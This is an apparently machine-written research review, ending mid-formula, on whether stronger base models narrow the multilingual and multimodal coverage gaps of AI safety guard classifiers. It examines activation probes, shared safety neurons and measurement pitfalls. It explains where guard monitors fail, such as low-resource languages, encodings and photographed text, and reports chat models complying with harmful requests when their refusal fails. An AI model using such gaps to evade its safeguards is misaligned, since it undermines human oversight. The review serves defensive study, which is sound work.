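# Whether stronger multilingual and multimodal base models close the coverage gaps of safety classifiers

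## What is a coverage gap, and why might a better base model close it?

A safety classifier is a program that labels an AI system's inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. Most current classifiers are language models. A developer takes a general-purpose model, called the base model, and trains it further on examples of harmful and harmless conversation to specialize in labeling messages. The result is called a guard model, and the AI system it checks is called the guarded model.

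A guard model that catches a dangerous request in English may miss the same request in Yoruba, in a photographed note or in Morse code. Its coverage gap is the difference between its performance on English text and on the same kind of harm in another language, modality or encoding. A modality is a kind of input, such as text, image, audio or video. An encoding, such as Morse code, rewrites text by fixed rules without changing its meaning.

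Developers keep improving base models for reasons unrelated to safety screening. If those improvements also close the coverage gaps, much of the problem will be solved without separate effort. Otherwise, someone will have to collect examples of harm in hundreds of languages and formats.

### Where a guard model sits

A guard model can check the user's prompt before the guarded model reads it, and can check the guarded model's response before the user reads it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on an openly released guard model, describes how the surrounding software allows, blocks, logs or reroutes a request after the prompt check, or escalates it for review. The response check needs the prompt as well, because an answer like "about two grams" can't be interpreted without its question. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the documentation for Llama Guard 4, tells developers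 to leave out the response when they check a prompt and to supply both when they check a response.

Guard models are one safeguard among several. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes a strategy of defence in depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release. If the guard model misses a harmful request, the guarded model may still refuse it. But the guarded model's safety training also rarely happens outside English, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers. So the guarded model may well refuse less in a language where the guard model is weak.

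### Two stages of training, with very different data

In the first stage, pretraining, the base model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large body of text and, in newer models, images and sound. The task does not involve judging harm. The Qwen team at Alibaba, whose models underlie several recent guard models, trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, up from 29 in the previous generation, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Alibaba reports 201 for the successor, Qwen3.5, with Hawaiian and Fijian among the additions, and trained it on trillions of tokens of combined text and visual data. A related model that also handles sound was trained on more than 100 million hours of audio-visual material, according to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026).

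The second stage is fine-tuning on labelled safety examples. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most later guard models follow, which treats classification as an instruction for a language model to carry out. The input contains a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, a note on whose message to judge and the required form of the answer. The model then produces "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the codes of the violated categories. The probability that the first word is "unsafe" serves as a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which an item counts as unsafe.

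Fine-tuning needs far less data than pretraining. Inan and colleagues trained on three quarters of their 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The Qwen team trained its own guard model on over 1.19 million samples, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). At a generous thousand tokens each, those samples would total about one thirty-thousandth of the text used to pretrain Qwen3.

Safety training data also covers far fewer languages than pretraining data. Text for pretraining exists wherever people write online, but a safety example needs a harmful message, a policy that explains why it is harmful and a judge who can read it. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open text datasets for language-model safety and found 113 exclusively in English. One dataset covered 106 languages through automatic translation from English, and the other 143 together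 covered 31. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) found the same concentration on English across nearly 300 publications.

Developers usually make up for missing safety data with machine translation. For *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) assembled 1.91 million training samples in 17 languages, of which 1.47 million were machine-translated and kept the safety labels of the English originals. The Qwen team, citing an "inherent scarcity" of multilingual safety data, translated its material into 15 additional languages. Chinese and English still make up almost half of that training set, eleven other named languages supply most of the rest, and all remaining languages together account for under 6%. Yet the team lists 119 supported languages and dialects, so the guard model was probably trained on no examples of harm in most of them. Its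 performance in those languages would then be transfer, also known as zero-shot transfer, which is performance on a language or modality absent from the safety training data.

Translation also has limits that translating more data would not remove. *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of guard models for Polish, points out that translation may miss the nuances of the target language. Translated data also covers only harms that somebody first wrote down in English, so it leaves out a slur with no English counterpart, or a poisonous product sold in one region under a local name.

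### The numbers that describe a gap

Suppose a tester gives a guard model 1,000 English prompts, 100 harmful and 900 harmless, and then the same prompts translated into a less widely used language.

| | English | Less-used language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts flagged | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 40% |
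| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 67% | 57% |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard model flags, and the miss rate is the share that it doesn't. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, which is 90 out of 135 for English. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either of them is low.

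On the same pair of tests, the coverage gap is 30 percentage points in recall and 0.18 in F1. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the F1 gap would not guess that the miss rate had quadrupled.

Recall alone is not enough, because a guard model that flags everything has perfect recall. Improving precision often worsens recall and vice versa, as Google notes in its introductory machine learning course, and an operator can trade one for the other by moving the threshold. Harmless messages can also have a coverage gap. If a language appears in the training data mainly in harmful examples, the guard model may learn to treat the language itself as a warning sign and block ordinary speakers' messages. For this reason, the training set for *HaloGuard 1.0* includes both harmful and harmless examples in each of its 46 languages.

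### One request in three forms

When a user asks in English text how to poison someone without being caught, the guard model splits the message into tokens, and the layers inherited from the base model turn these into internal activations that represent its meaning. Fine-tuning on many similar requests has trained the model to label meanings of this kind "unsafe". The classifier can still miss the request, most plausibly because the user presents it as part of a story or because it resembles a legitimate question in toxicology.

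Now suppose the user writes in a low-resource language, one with little text available for training. The base model may have been trained on too little of it to capture the prompt's meaning, or may capture the topic but not the intent. Or the model may capture the meaning, but the association between that meaning and "unsafe", learned mostly from English, may not transfer. Whether it transfers depends on shared representations, internal activations that are similar for the same meaning across languages. The association can also transfer weakly, so that the score rises but stays below a threshold the operator chose using English data. These failures all produce the same result, a harmful prompt marked safe, but they need different fixes.

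In the third form, the user photographs a handwritten note in English and types only "please answer this". A guard model that reads only text receives just those harmless typed words. Such models are common. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate audio and video, includes two guard models, one of them Qwen3Guard, that read only the text even when the prompt contains an image. A guard model with vision can also process the photo, but it must read the handwriting and then recognize any harm in the text. Llama Guard 4 judges images and text together, using the same vision encoder (the component that converts pixels into a form the language model can process) as the Llama 4 models it was built to protect. Meta did not design it to classify images alone, and asks for the accompanying text to be in English.

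Checking the response gives the guard model a second chance to catch what it missed in the prompt, but this helps more with some gaps than with others. The photographed note will probably draw an answer in ordinary English text, which the guard model handles well. A question in a low-resource language will probably be answered in that language, so the second check has the same gap as the first.

### Three expectations about better base models

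On one view, guard models inherit their generalization from the base model. Fine-tuning only teaches the model what counts as harm, and the model can then apply this to any content the base model understands. The idea dates from the start of the field, when Inan and colleagues argued that small models limited what earlier moderation tools could do. *CREST* (2025) applies it by fine-tuning XLM-R, a pretrained multilingual model, on safety data in 13 languages, chosen from clusters of similar languages, to build a classifier for 100. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) extends the view across modalities, arguing that safety concepts learned from multimodal examples carry over to plain text. If this view is right, switching to a better base model should shrink the coverage gap even when the safety data stays the same.

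The opposing view is that coverage depends on the safety data, whatever the base model. A model can read Hausa and still not know what people in northern Nigeria regard as incitement, because that depends on local norms. According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026), work that builds local datasets shares the premise that safety quality depends mainly on how well the training data covers local language and local definitions of harm. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026) calls the assumption that safety behaviour generalizes beyond English dangerous and unsubstantiated. *CultureGuard* (2025) grants that some transfer happens but still treats explicit multilingual data as necessary, and *SingGuard* (2026) makes a parallel case for training on images that are harmful in themselves. If this view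 is right, new safety data should help a good deal even on an old base model, while upgrading the base model without new data should help little.

A formula from neighbouring research makes the disagreement more exact. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, study whether chat models refuse harmful prompts, not whether classifiers flag them. They write the probability of a safe response as

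P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The model's general robustness is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. On the side of difficulty, β is how hard the prompt is in English, γ is how hard the language is to process overall, and τ is whatever extra trouble this prompt causes in this language. Carried over to guard models, the inheritance view is roughly a bet that γ accounts for most of the gap, since broader pretraining ought to lower it. The data view puts the weight on δ and τ.

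The third expectation, the long-tail view, is that gaps will stay open because new forms keep appearing. The long tail is the mass of languages, encodings and formats that are each rare but together numerous. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that no evaluation programme can cover them all in depth. It adds that an attacker can use any language, even one that few people ordinarily use with the system. A hundred languages, ten encodings and four modalities make 4,000 combinations, before counting sentences that mix languages. Better base models may not help, because the same progress lets the models that classifiers guard read more forms too. Someone who holds this view can accept that the average gap will shrink but doubt that the worst one will.

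### What would count as the gap shrinking

To close a coverage gap, a guard model's recall in the other language or modality has to rise towards its recall in English, on the same kinds of harm and without more false positives. A smaller gap isn't enough to show this, because the gap also shrinks when the model gets worse at English. The improvement can be credited to the base model only if it appears in languages or modalities that the safety data left out. Results should be reported for each language, since an average over ten languages can improve while one of them does not.

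That describes the absolute gap, which compares the guard model with itself in English. Actual risk depends more on how the guard model compares with the model it guards. If neither model can understand a request, missing it does little harm. *All Languages Matter* (2023) made a similar point when it called for safety alignment outside English to match the underlying model's multilingual capability. The relative gap applies that standard to guard models by counting only the harmful requests that the guarded model can understand well enough to act on.

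The absolute and relative gaps can move in opposite directions. In the invented test above, the guard model flagged 60 of 100 harmful prompts in the less-used language. Suppose the guarded model understood 60 of the 100, and the guard model flagged 54 of those. The guard model's recall on the prompts the guarded model understood was then 90%, the same as in English, so the relative gap was zero even though the absolute gap was 30 points. A year later the operator upgrades both models. The new guard model flags 75 of the 100 prompts and English recall stays at 90%, so the absolute gap halves to 15 points. But the new guarded model understands all 100, so the relative gap rises from zero to 15 points, and the number of harmful prompts that the guarded model understands and the guard model misses rises from 6 to 25.

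Such a divergence is plausible in practice because operators want guard models to be cheap to run. Inan and colleagues built theirs on the smallest of the three available Llama 2 models, partly to hold down running costs. A small guard model can improve with every generation of base models and still handle fewer languages than the large model it protects.

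## How can harm learned in English be recognised in another language or modality?

The inheritance view relies on the base model representing the same content similarly across languages and modalities. Each layer of a language model computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token in a message. Averaging a layer's lists over the whole message gives a single point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A classifier trained on English examples learns a boundary through this space, with most of the harmful messages on one side. If the Swahili translation of a harmful request lands close to its English original, it falls on the same side, and the classifier catches it without any Swahili training. If it lands far from the original, more English examples won't help much.

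### Early transfer and its failures

This kind of overlap arises without anyone designing it. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained XLM-R, the model that *CREST* builds on, to guess hidden words in web text from 100 languages, without giving it any translations. They then fine-tuned it on English examples to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy averaged 80.9% across the test's 15 languages, 14.6 points higher than multilingual BERT, an earlier model of the same type.

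The same experiments showed that adding languages to a model leaves less capacity for each. At a fixed model size, going from 7 languages to 15 improved results, especially for low-resource languages, which benefit from related languages with more data. Beyond 15, performance fell in all languages. Average accuracy on the reasoning task dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. Conneau and colleagues named this the "curse of multilinguality". Widening the model removed the loss at 30 languages but not at 100.

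Large base models now have far more capacity than XLM-R, but the smallest Qwen3Guard model has about as many parameters as XLM-R, 0.6 billion, to cover 119 languages.

Early attempts to transfer hate speech detection between languages had mixed results. Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, fine-tuned multilingual BERT on posts in English, Italian and Spanish and tested it across the three languages. For hatred of immigrants, a model trained on English scored an F1 of 0.63 on Spanish, the same as a model trained on Spanish. For hatred of women, a model trained on English scored 0.45 on Italian, compared with 0.81 for one trained on Italian.

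Much of the difference came from swearing. Some common Italian exclamations are literally insults to women, but people use them to vent frustration, for instance at a broken washing machine. English doesn't use equivalent words this way, so the transferred model flagged the posts as if the words were meant literally. It correctly labelled only 3% of the 294 Italian test posts with such expressions, and nearly all of its errors were false positives. The Italian-trained model labelled 99% correctly.

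Nozza also repeated the experiment with XLM-R, in effect upgrading the base model while keeping the safety data the same. The gap between English-trained and Italian-trained models on Italian narrowed from 0.36 to 0.20, but the gap in transfer from Italian to Spanish widened from 0.38 to 0.46. A little local data helped at least as much as the upgrade. Adding 1% of the Italian training set, about 25 posts, raised the F1 of a multilingual BERT trained on English and Spanish from 0.44 to 0.66. *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (2022) also treats zero-shot transfer as inadequate for hate speech and explores ways to use small amounts of target-language data more effectively.

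These models were small by today's standards, and a current base model has probably processed enough Italian to represent the phrases as exclamations. Some evidence suggests that larger models share more of their internal features between languages. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when a user asks Claude models for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, the same features for smallness and oppositeness activate in all three languages. The model then converts the answer into the language of the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did.

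This is close to the best evidence for the inheritance view because it connects sharing to scale. But it rests on simple prompts and a comparison of two models, and all three languages have plenty of training text.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports experiments with models pretrained on different proportions of English. The models formed representations shared across languages even when no language dominated pretraining, and their last layers converted these representations into the words of a particular language.

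### How OMNIGUARD finds the shared layers

If some layers are more language-neutral than others, a classifier should do better by reading those. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea with an activation classifier, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of processing the text with a separate model.

They began with ordinary sentences that have nothing to do with safety, taken from a standard translation dataset in 53 languages. They also rewrote the sentences in 20 encodings, such as shifted alphabets. They ran every version through Llama-3.3-70B, recorded the activations at each layer and averaged them over the tokens of the sentence. Then they gave each layer a Universality Score, or U-Score:

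U = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − (1/(N(N−1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(eᵢ, lⱼ)

Here N is the number of English sentences, eᵢ is the averaged activation for the i-th sentence, and lᵢ is the averaged activation for its translation. Cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The first term is the average similarity between a sentence and its translation. The second term is the average similarity across the N(N−1) mismatched pairs, in which a sentence is paired with the translation of a different sentence.

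The subtraction matters because in some layers all activations point roughly the same way. Suppose true pairs in one layer have a similarity of 0.95 and mismatched pairs 0.93. The layer's U-Score is 0.02 because it barely distinguishes one meaning from another, even though the 0.95 alone would make it look very language-neutral. A layer with 0.70 for true pairs and 0.30 for mismatched ones scores 0.40 and is far more useful.

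In Llama-3.3-70B, the score peaked at layer 57 of 81. It was much lower for the encodings than for natural languages, so the model apparently represents an encoded sentence very differently from its plain original.

Verma and colleagues introduced examples of harm only at this stage. They translated 2,800 English examples, half harmful and half harmless, into the other languages and encodings, and used half of the resulting 73 language versions for training. Without changing Llama itself, they trained a small network with two hidden layers to predict from the layer-57 activations whether an example was harmful or harmless. The guarded model already computes these activations when it answers the user, so the check adds almost no time, but an operator can use it only with access to the model's internals.

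The classifier's accuracy depended on which layer it was trained on. Across four toxicity datasets, including Thai and Ukrainian ones, it averaged 64.4% at layer 10, 73.4% at layer 57, 68.3% at layer 75 and 59.1% at the last layer. On the Ukrainian data, accuracy was 73.1% at layer 57 but 51.2% at the last layer, hardly better than a coin flip.

That comparison is good evidence that depth matters, but weaker evidence for the U-Score itself, because it includes no other layer near 57, and a nearby layer with a lower U-Score might have done just as well. The classifier had also trained on harmful examples translated into dozens of languages, so its accuracy of about 82% on the languages left out of training reflects both the base model and the broad safety data.

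Verma and colleagues also compared the classifier's accuracy with how well its base model, Llama, understands each language or encoding. As a rough measure of understanding, they had Llama judge whether film-review sentences were positive or negative in 72 translated versions. The classifier generally detected harm better where Llama judged sentiment well, but in some cases it was still fairly accurate where Llama's judgments were close to chance. Recognizing that a message is about something dangerous may take less understanding than working out whether a reviewer liked a film.

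### Captions and transcripts in place of translations

The U-Score formula works for any two forms of the same content. Verma and colleagues applied it to images by replacing the sentence and its translation with a caption and its image. They used 517 examples and the vision-language model Molmo-7B, and the score peaked at layer 22 of 28. For sound, they used 636 recordings with transcripts and LLaMA-Omni 8B, a model that accepts speech. The score peaked at layer 21 of 32. In these two models, the representation of an image or a recording is close to that of a text with the same meaning, but only in the later layers.

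Molmo-7B generated the image captions, so the similarity score compares each image with what the model detected in it. If the model misses a small warning label on a bottle, the caption will omit it, but the similarity score can still be high.

The experiments also did not test whether harm learned from text carries over to other modalities. The image classifier was trained on harmful and harmless images paired with queries, and the audio classifier on English examples converted to speech. Their average accuracies of 88% on images and 93% on audio show that a small classifier can detect harm from those layers when it has training examples in the right modality. To test the inheritance view, researchers would need to train a classifier on text alone and then give it the photographed note.

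### Safety features and language features

A high U-Score means that a layer represents meaning similarly across languages overall, but the features that matter for safety might still differ. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) looks for these features with sparse autoencoders. A model packs many concepts into the same few thousand numbers, and a sparse autoencoder is an additional network that separates them. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rewrites 4,096 activations as 32,768 features, with only around 70 active at a time, so that each feature tends to correspond to one concept.

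The researchers gave Llama, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B risky questions about technology in eight languages and had other language models judge the answers. For each language and layer, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful answer, the five that best predicted a harmless answer or a refusal, and the five that best identified the language of the question. Each feature pushes the model's activations in a particular direction. They compared these directions to measure how similar the safety features of two languages are, and how closely safety features align with language features. They call the alignment between safety and language features entanglement.

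Early layers held almost no information about whether the answer would be harmful. This signal was strongest in the last third of the layers, in every language for Qwen and Gemma and with a few exceptions for Llama. But in Llama and Gemma, the safety features of different languages were most alike in the middle third. In Qwen, they were most alike near the end, where the safety signal was also strong.

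Entanglement also differed by model. In Llama and Qwen, the features that predict harmful answers aligned most closely with language features in the late layers, while in Gemma this alignment was weakest in those layers. To check that the measure reflects something real, Upadhyaya and Sikdar replaced Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones during generation. Llama, whose Vietnamese and Chinese safety features had little in common, kept answering in Vietnamese. In Qwen, where the two sets were very similar and closely tied to language, the share of Vietnamese lines in the answers fell by 61 percentage points.

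In the late layers of all three models, English safety features resembled those of other languages least, which is some evidence against the inheritance view. Their similarity to those of any other language peaked at about 0.1 in Llama and Gemma and 0.25 in Qwen, whereas the similarity between Indonesian and Vietnamese features reached 0.75 in Qwen. Since most safety data is in English, developers may be transferring from the least typical language. But five features per language is a small sample, and English may share other features that matter less individually but more together. The eight languages also don't include any with very little data.

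### What the last layer loses

A standard guard model classifies messages from the last layer, where a language model predicts the next word. If Llama and Qwen are typical, the safety signal in that layer is strong but depends partly on the language of the message. A boundary between safe and harmful messages learned from English examples may then be in the wrong place for Hindi. The problem should be smaller with a base model like Gemma. Guard models built on two base models that cover the same languages could therefore have quite different coverage gaps.

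*OMNIGUARD*'s poor result at the last layer fits this account. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly against relying on the last layer. They trained a small classifier on selected activations from all layers of a general-purpose model and compared it with guard models fine-tuned from the same base. Across seven benchmarks, its average F1 (out of 100) was 86.7 against 83.4 for Qwen3Guard-4B, and 86.3 against 77.0 for Llama Guard 3 8B. The comparison slightly favours the new classifier because it had trained on the training portions of those benchmarks, but it also did better on a benchmark absent from its training.

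Different layers of a model may also contain different evidence of harm. According to *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026), layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B responds more to harmful intent and deception, and layer 15 to broader violations of safety policy. Some of the layers most sensitive to safety are shared by several languages, while others are specific to one.

How much a classifier loses by using the last layer instead of an earlier one probably depends on its task. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports a layer-by-layer test on Qwen3-4B, in which a simple classifier judged records of AI agents at work. Its F1 peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 of 36 and was still 79.0 at the last layer. This loss of about two points is much smaller than the 14 points lost in *OMNIGUARD*'s test, which included Thai and Ukrainian. The last layer may keep most of the information about harm but lose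 much of what makes it comparable across languages, though the contrast is only suggestive because the models and tasks differed.

These results may not carry over fully to guard models. The last layer of an ordinary chat model prepares the next word of a reply, usually in the user's language, so language features are to be expected there. A guard model always answers "safe" or "unsafe", and fine-tuning it for that answer could teach it to carry the shared information from the middle layers through to the last. None of these experiments compares the layers of a fine-tuned guard model across languages, so how far this happens is unknown.

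The two studies also use "middle" and "late" differently. Verma and colleagues place layer 57 of 81 in the middle of Llama-3.3-70B, but it is 70% of the way through the model and would count as late under the equal thirds that Upadhyaya and Sikdar use. The studies therefore disagree less than their summaries suggest, and both are compatible with reading a layer some distance before the end.

### Shared safety neurons and pathways

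Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that make refusals transfer between languages. An early candidate was a single direction in the activations. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested whether a refusal direction found in one language also works in others. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and found that the direction is universal only to a degree. Harmful and harmless prompts form fairly distinct groups in English and less distinct ones in Belarusian, but they overlap heavily in Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba.

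In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified the neurons in each language that strongly affect the model's output on harmful requests but not on ordinary ones, then kept those that also appear in the English set. These shared safety neurons make up less than 0.3% of all neurons. With them disabled, Qwen3-8B fulfilled 28% of harmful requests in languages other than English, up from 18%. Disabling the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. Refusals were also more reliable in languages with more shared neurons.

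By this definition, a neuron counts as shared only if English uses it. The method would therefore miss anything that Arabic and Russian share with each other but not with English, and the sparse-autoencoder results suggest they may share a lot. The correlation between shared neurons and reliable refusal is also hard to interpret, because a language with more training text might have both more shared neurons and better refusals without one causing the other. The disabling experiment is stronger evidence, and it shows that refusal does depend on the shared neurons, but only partly.

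*Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that single neurons are too small a unit of analysis. It traces chains of neurons across neighbouring layers, called safety pathways, by recording which neurons become active together and how a change in one affects the next. Disabling the pathways shared with English raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-8B fulfilled on one benchmark from 33% to 92%. Oddly, disabling all the pathways, including the shared ones, raised it only to 83%, so the sizes of these effects are only a rough guide.

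They attribute the language gap to a routing failure. A model may answer a general-knowledge question correctly in a low-resource language and then comply with a harmful request in the same language. It evidently understands the language, but the harmful request doesn't activate the pathway that leads to refusal.

Both groups improved refusals by fine-tuning only the safety-related parts, less than 1% of the model's parameters, on safety examples translated into the target languages. The models already had these shared parts but needed multilingual data to use them reliably.

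### Recognizing harm is easier than refusing it

These neuron and pathway studies measure whether a chat model refuses. Even the "harm features" in the sparse-autoencoder study, where all the questions were risky, predict whether the model answers harmfully. A classifier instead has to tell harmful messages from harmless ones, which a chat model might do internally even when it complies.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested how often three chat models refuse harmful prompts in 23 languages and, separately, how well the models' activations distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Refusal of harmful prompts fell from 88% in high-resource languages to 44% in low-resource ones. They then scored each prompt along a direction that separates harmful from harmless activations in ten high-resource languages.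 The AUROC, which is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), stayed above 0.85 in most languages, including many in which the models rarely refused.

Harmful prompts in low-resource languages still scored above harmless ones but lower than their English equivalents, so many fell below a threshold set on high-resource languages. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts in the target language were often enough to set a better threshold. If Aziz and colleagues are right, the classifier's problem is smaller than refusal rates suggest, and much of the coverage gap can be closed with little labelled data.

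Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, think that the apparent transfer of harm detection from English to other languages depends on easy test material. When the harmless prompts are everyday instructions, a classifier can succeed by noticing topic or wording. They trained a classifier on a model's activations for English prompts and tested it in nine other languages, once with everyday instructions as the harmless prompts and once with harmless prompts worded like harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. With the everyday instructions, AUROC in Qwen2.5-7B was at least 0.977 in every language. With the prompts worded like harmful ones, it was 0.993 in French and 0.931 in Hindi, but fell to 0.791 in Telugu, 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, showed the same pattern.

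Poor machine translation may explain part of the Amharic figure, since the Amharic translations were the worst. It doesn't explain the Telugu figure, because translations into Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese were of about equal quality by an automatic measure, yet the drop from easy to look-alike prompts was 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. In the low-resource languages, the models seem to represent what a message is about more reliably than what its author wants. A classifier can then catch a good share of the harm, but it also flags innocent questions that mention dangerous things.

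The look-alike test also complicates the choice of layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the English classifier separated harmful prompts from everyday ones best at layer 13 of 28, but needed layer 23 to separate them from look-alikes. In Aya, the corresponding layers were 3 and 20 of 32. Fine distinctions of intent seem to form in late layers, where the safety features of different languages have already begun to diverge in Llama and Gemma. Balani and Panda chose their layers by performance in English. A layer chosen for its U-Score might transfer better to Amharic or Swahili, or it might come too early to separate harmful prompts from look-alikes.

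## How should a gap be measured before a trend is read from it?

To tell whether coverage gaps are shrinking, researchers have to compare classifiers released months or years apart, usually using scores that different teams published. But even the same classifier on the same test set can have a small gap or a very large one, depending on one setting.

### One classifier, two gaps

*RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024) tests toxicity detection in 28 languages. Professional translators adapted its 1,000 English prompts, which were taken from Reddit sentences. The Qwen team later ran Qwen3Guard on the test in 40 languages.

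Qwen3Guard gives every message one of three labels: safe, controversial or unsafe. The middle label is for messages whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the operator's policy. In strict mode the operator treats controversial messages as unsafe, and in loose mode as safe. The model and its labels are the same in both modes. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists these F1 scores (out of 100) on RTP-LX:

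| Classifier | English | Average of 30 other languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 92.1 | 83.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 74.8 | 43.9 | 30.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 46.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 37.6 | 42.7 | −5.1 |

Switching Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode lowers its score by 17.3 points in English and 40.0 points in the other languages. The switch only changes whether messages labeled controversial count as unsafe or safe, so the model must apply that label to far more of the harmful prompts in other languages than in English.

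F1 understates this loss. If nearly every prompt in a test is harmful, nearly every flag is correct, and F1 is roughly 2R/(1 + R), where R is recall. Under that assumption, the F1 scores imply recall of about 85% in English and 72% in other languages in strict mode, and about 60% and 28% in loose mode.

The two modes are in effect two thresholds on one scale of harmfulness. The Qwen team trained pairs of classifiers on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one flagged more readily than the other. They labelled an item "controversial" when the two disagreed, so the label marks cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Most harmful English prompts score well past that boundary, but many of their counterparts in other languages score close to it. Aziz and colleagues found the same pattern for low-resource languages inside chat models.

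The choice of mode changes which languages look well covered. Japanese is 0.8 points behind English in strict mode and 20.9 points behind in loose mode. Spanish is 3.2 points behind English in strict mode and 2.6 points ahead in loose mode. Comparing an older model's loose score with a newer model's strict score could therefore show the Japanese gap shrinking by more than 20 points when nothing had improved.

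On other tests, the mode hardly affects the gap. In *WildGuardTestJP*, Kavumba, Bertolissi and colleagues translated WildGuardTest, a set of chatbot prompts and responses, into Japanese. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 87.9 on the Japanese prompts in strict mode and 86.2 in loose mode. It scored 88.9 and 85.6 on the English originals, so the gap is 1.0 in strict mode and −0.6 in loose mode, where the Japanese score is higher.

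Results on RTP-LX probably change so much because it has more borderline material. De Wynter and colleagues chose half of its English prompts because they had toxic continuations, even though an automatic scorer had rated the prompts themselves below its toxicity threshold. A reasonable policy could allow many of those prompts.

### How much of the gap comes from the threshold

An operator could try to remove the part of the gap caused by the threshold by setting a separate threshold for each language. Du, Nguyen and colleagues measured how much this helps in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026). They tested 25 models fine-tuned to choose among fixed options and give a probability for each, in 14 languages and on tasks that included safety classification. For each model, they found the confidence level above which 95% of its English answers were right. Above that same level, only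 90.0% of Tamil answers were right on average across the models, because confidence fell less than accuracy did.

With 500 labelled examples per language to reset the threshold, accuracy returned to 94.9% on average, but the models answered fewer questions. At 95% accuracy they could answer 85% of the English questions but only 60% of the Tamil ones, partly because their confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil. A few hundred examples can correct a misplaced threshold, but they can't fix this weaker separation.

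Some researchers measure the gap without choosing a threshold. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models in English and seven Southeast Asian languages and scored them by AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every possible threshold. On general prompts, the models averaged 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English.

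A threshold-free score is good for comparing what models can distinguish. But a deployed classifier uses one threshold, which the operator probably chose using English data, so the gap users experience may be much larger than the gap in that score.

### Small gaps and weak classifiers

Llama Guard 4 would be the best classifier in the table above if we judged only by the gap between English and the other languages. Its F1 is higher in the other languages than in English, but it is low in both. Policy may explain some of the low scores, since a model built to catch dangerous requests need not flag every rude sentence. Either way, the small gap is not evidence of good coverage, because a classifier that flags nothing in any language also has no gap.

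A classifier that flags everything also has no gap, and it scores well on tests where most items are harmful. If a share h of the items is harmful, flagging every item gives a recall of 1, a precision of h and an F1 of 2h/(1 + h). That F1 is 0.67 when half the items are harmful and 0.95 when 90% are, which is higher than Qwen3Guard's 0.921 in English. On such a test, a new model that had only started flagging more text in unfamiliar languages, harmful or not, would appear to have closed its gap.

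De Wynter and colleagues warn about this kind of "lazy learner" and recommend a measure that corrects for chance, Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

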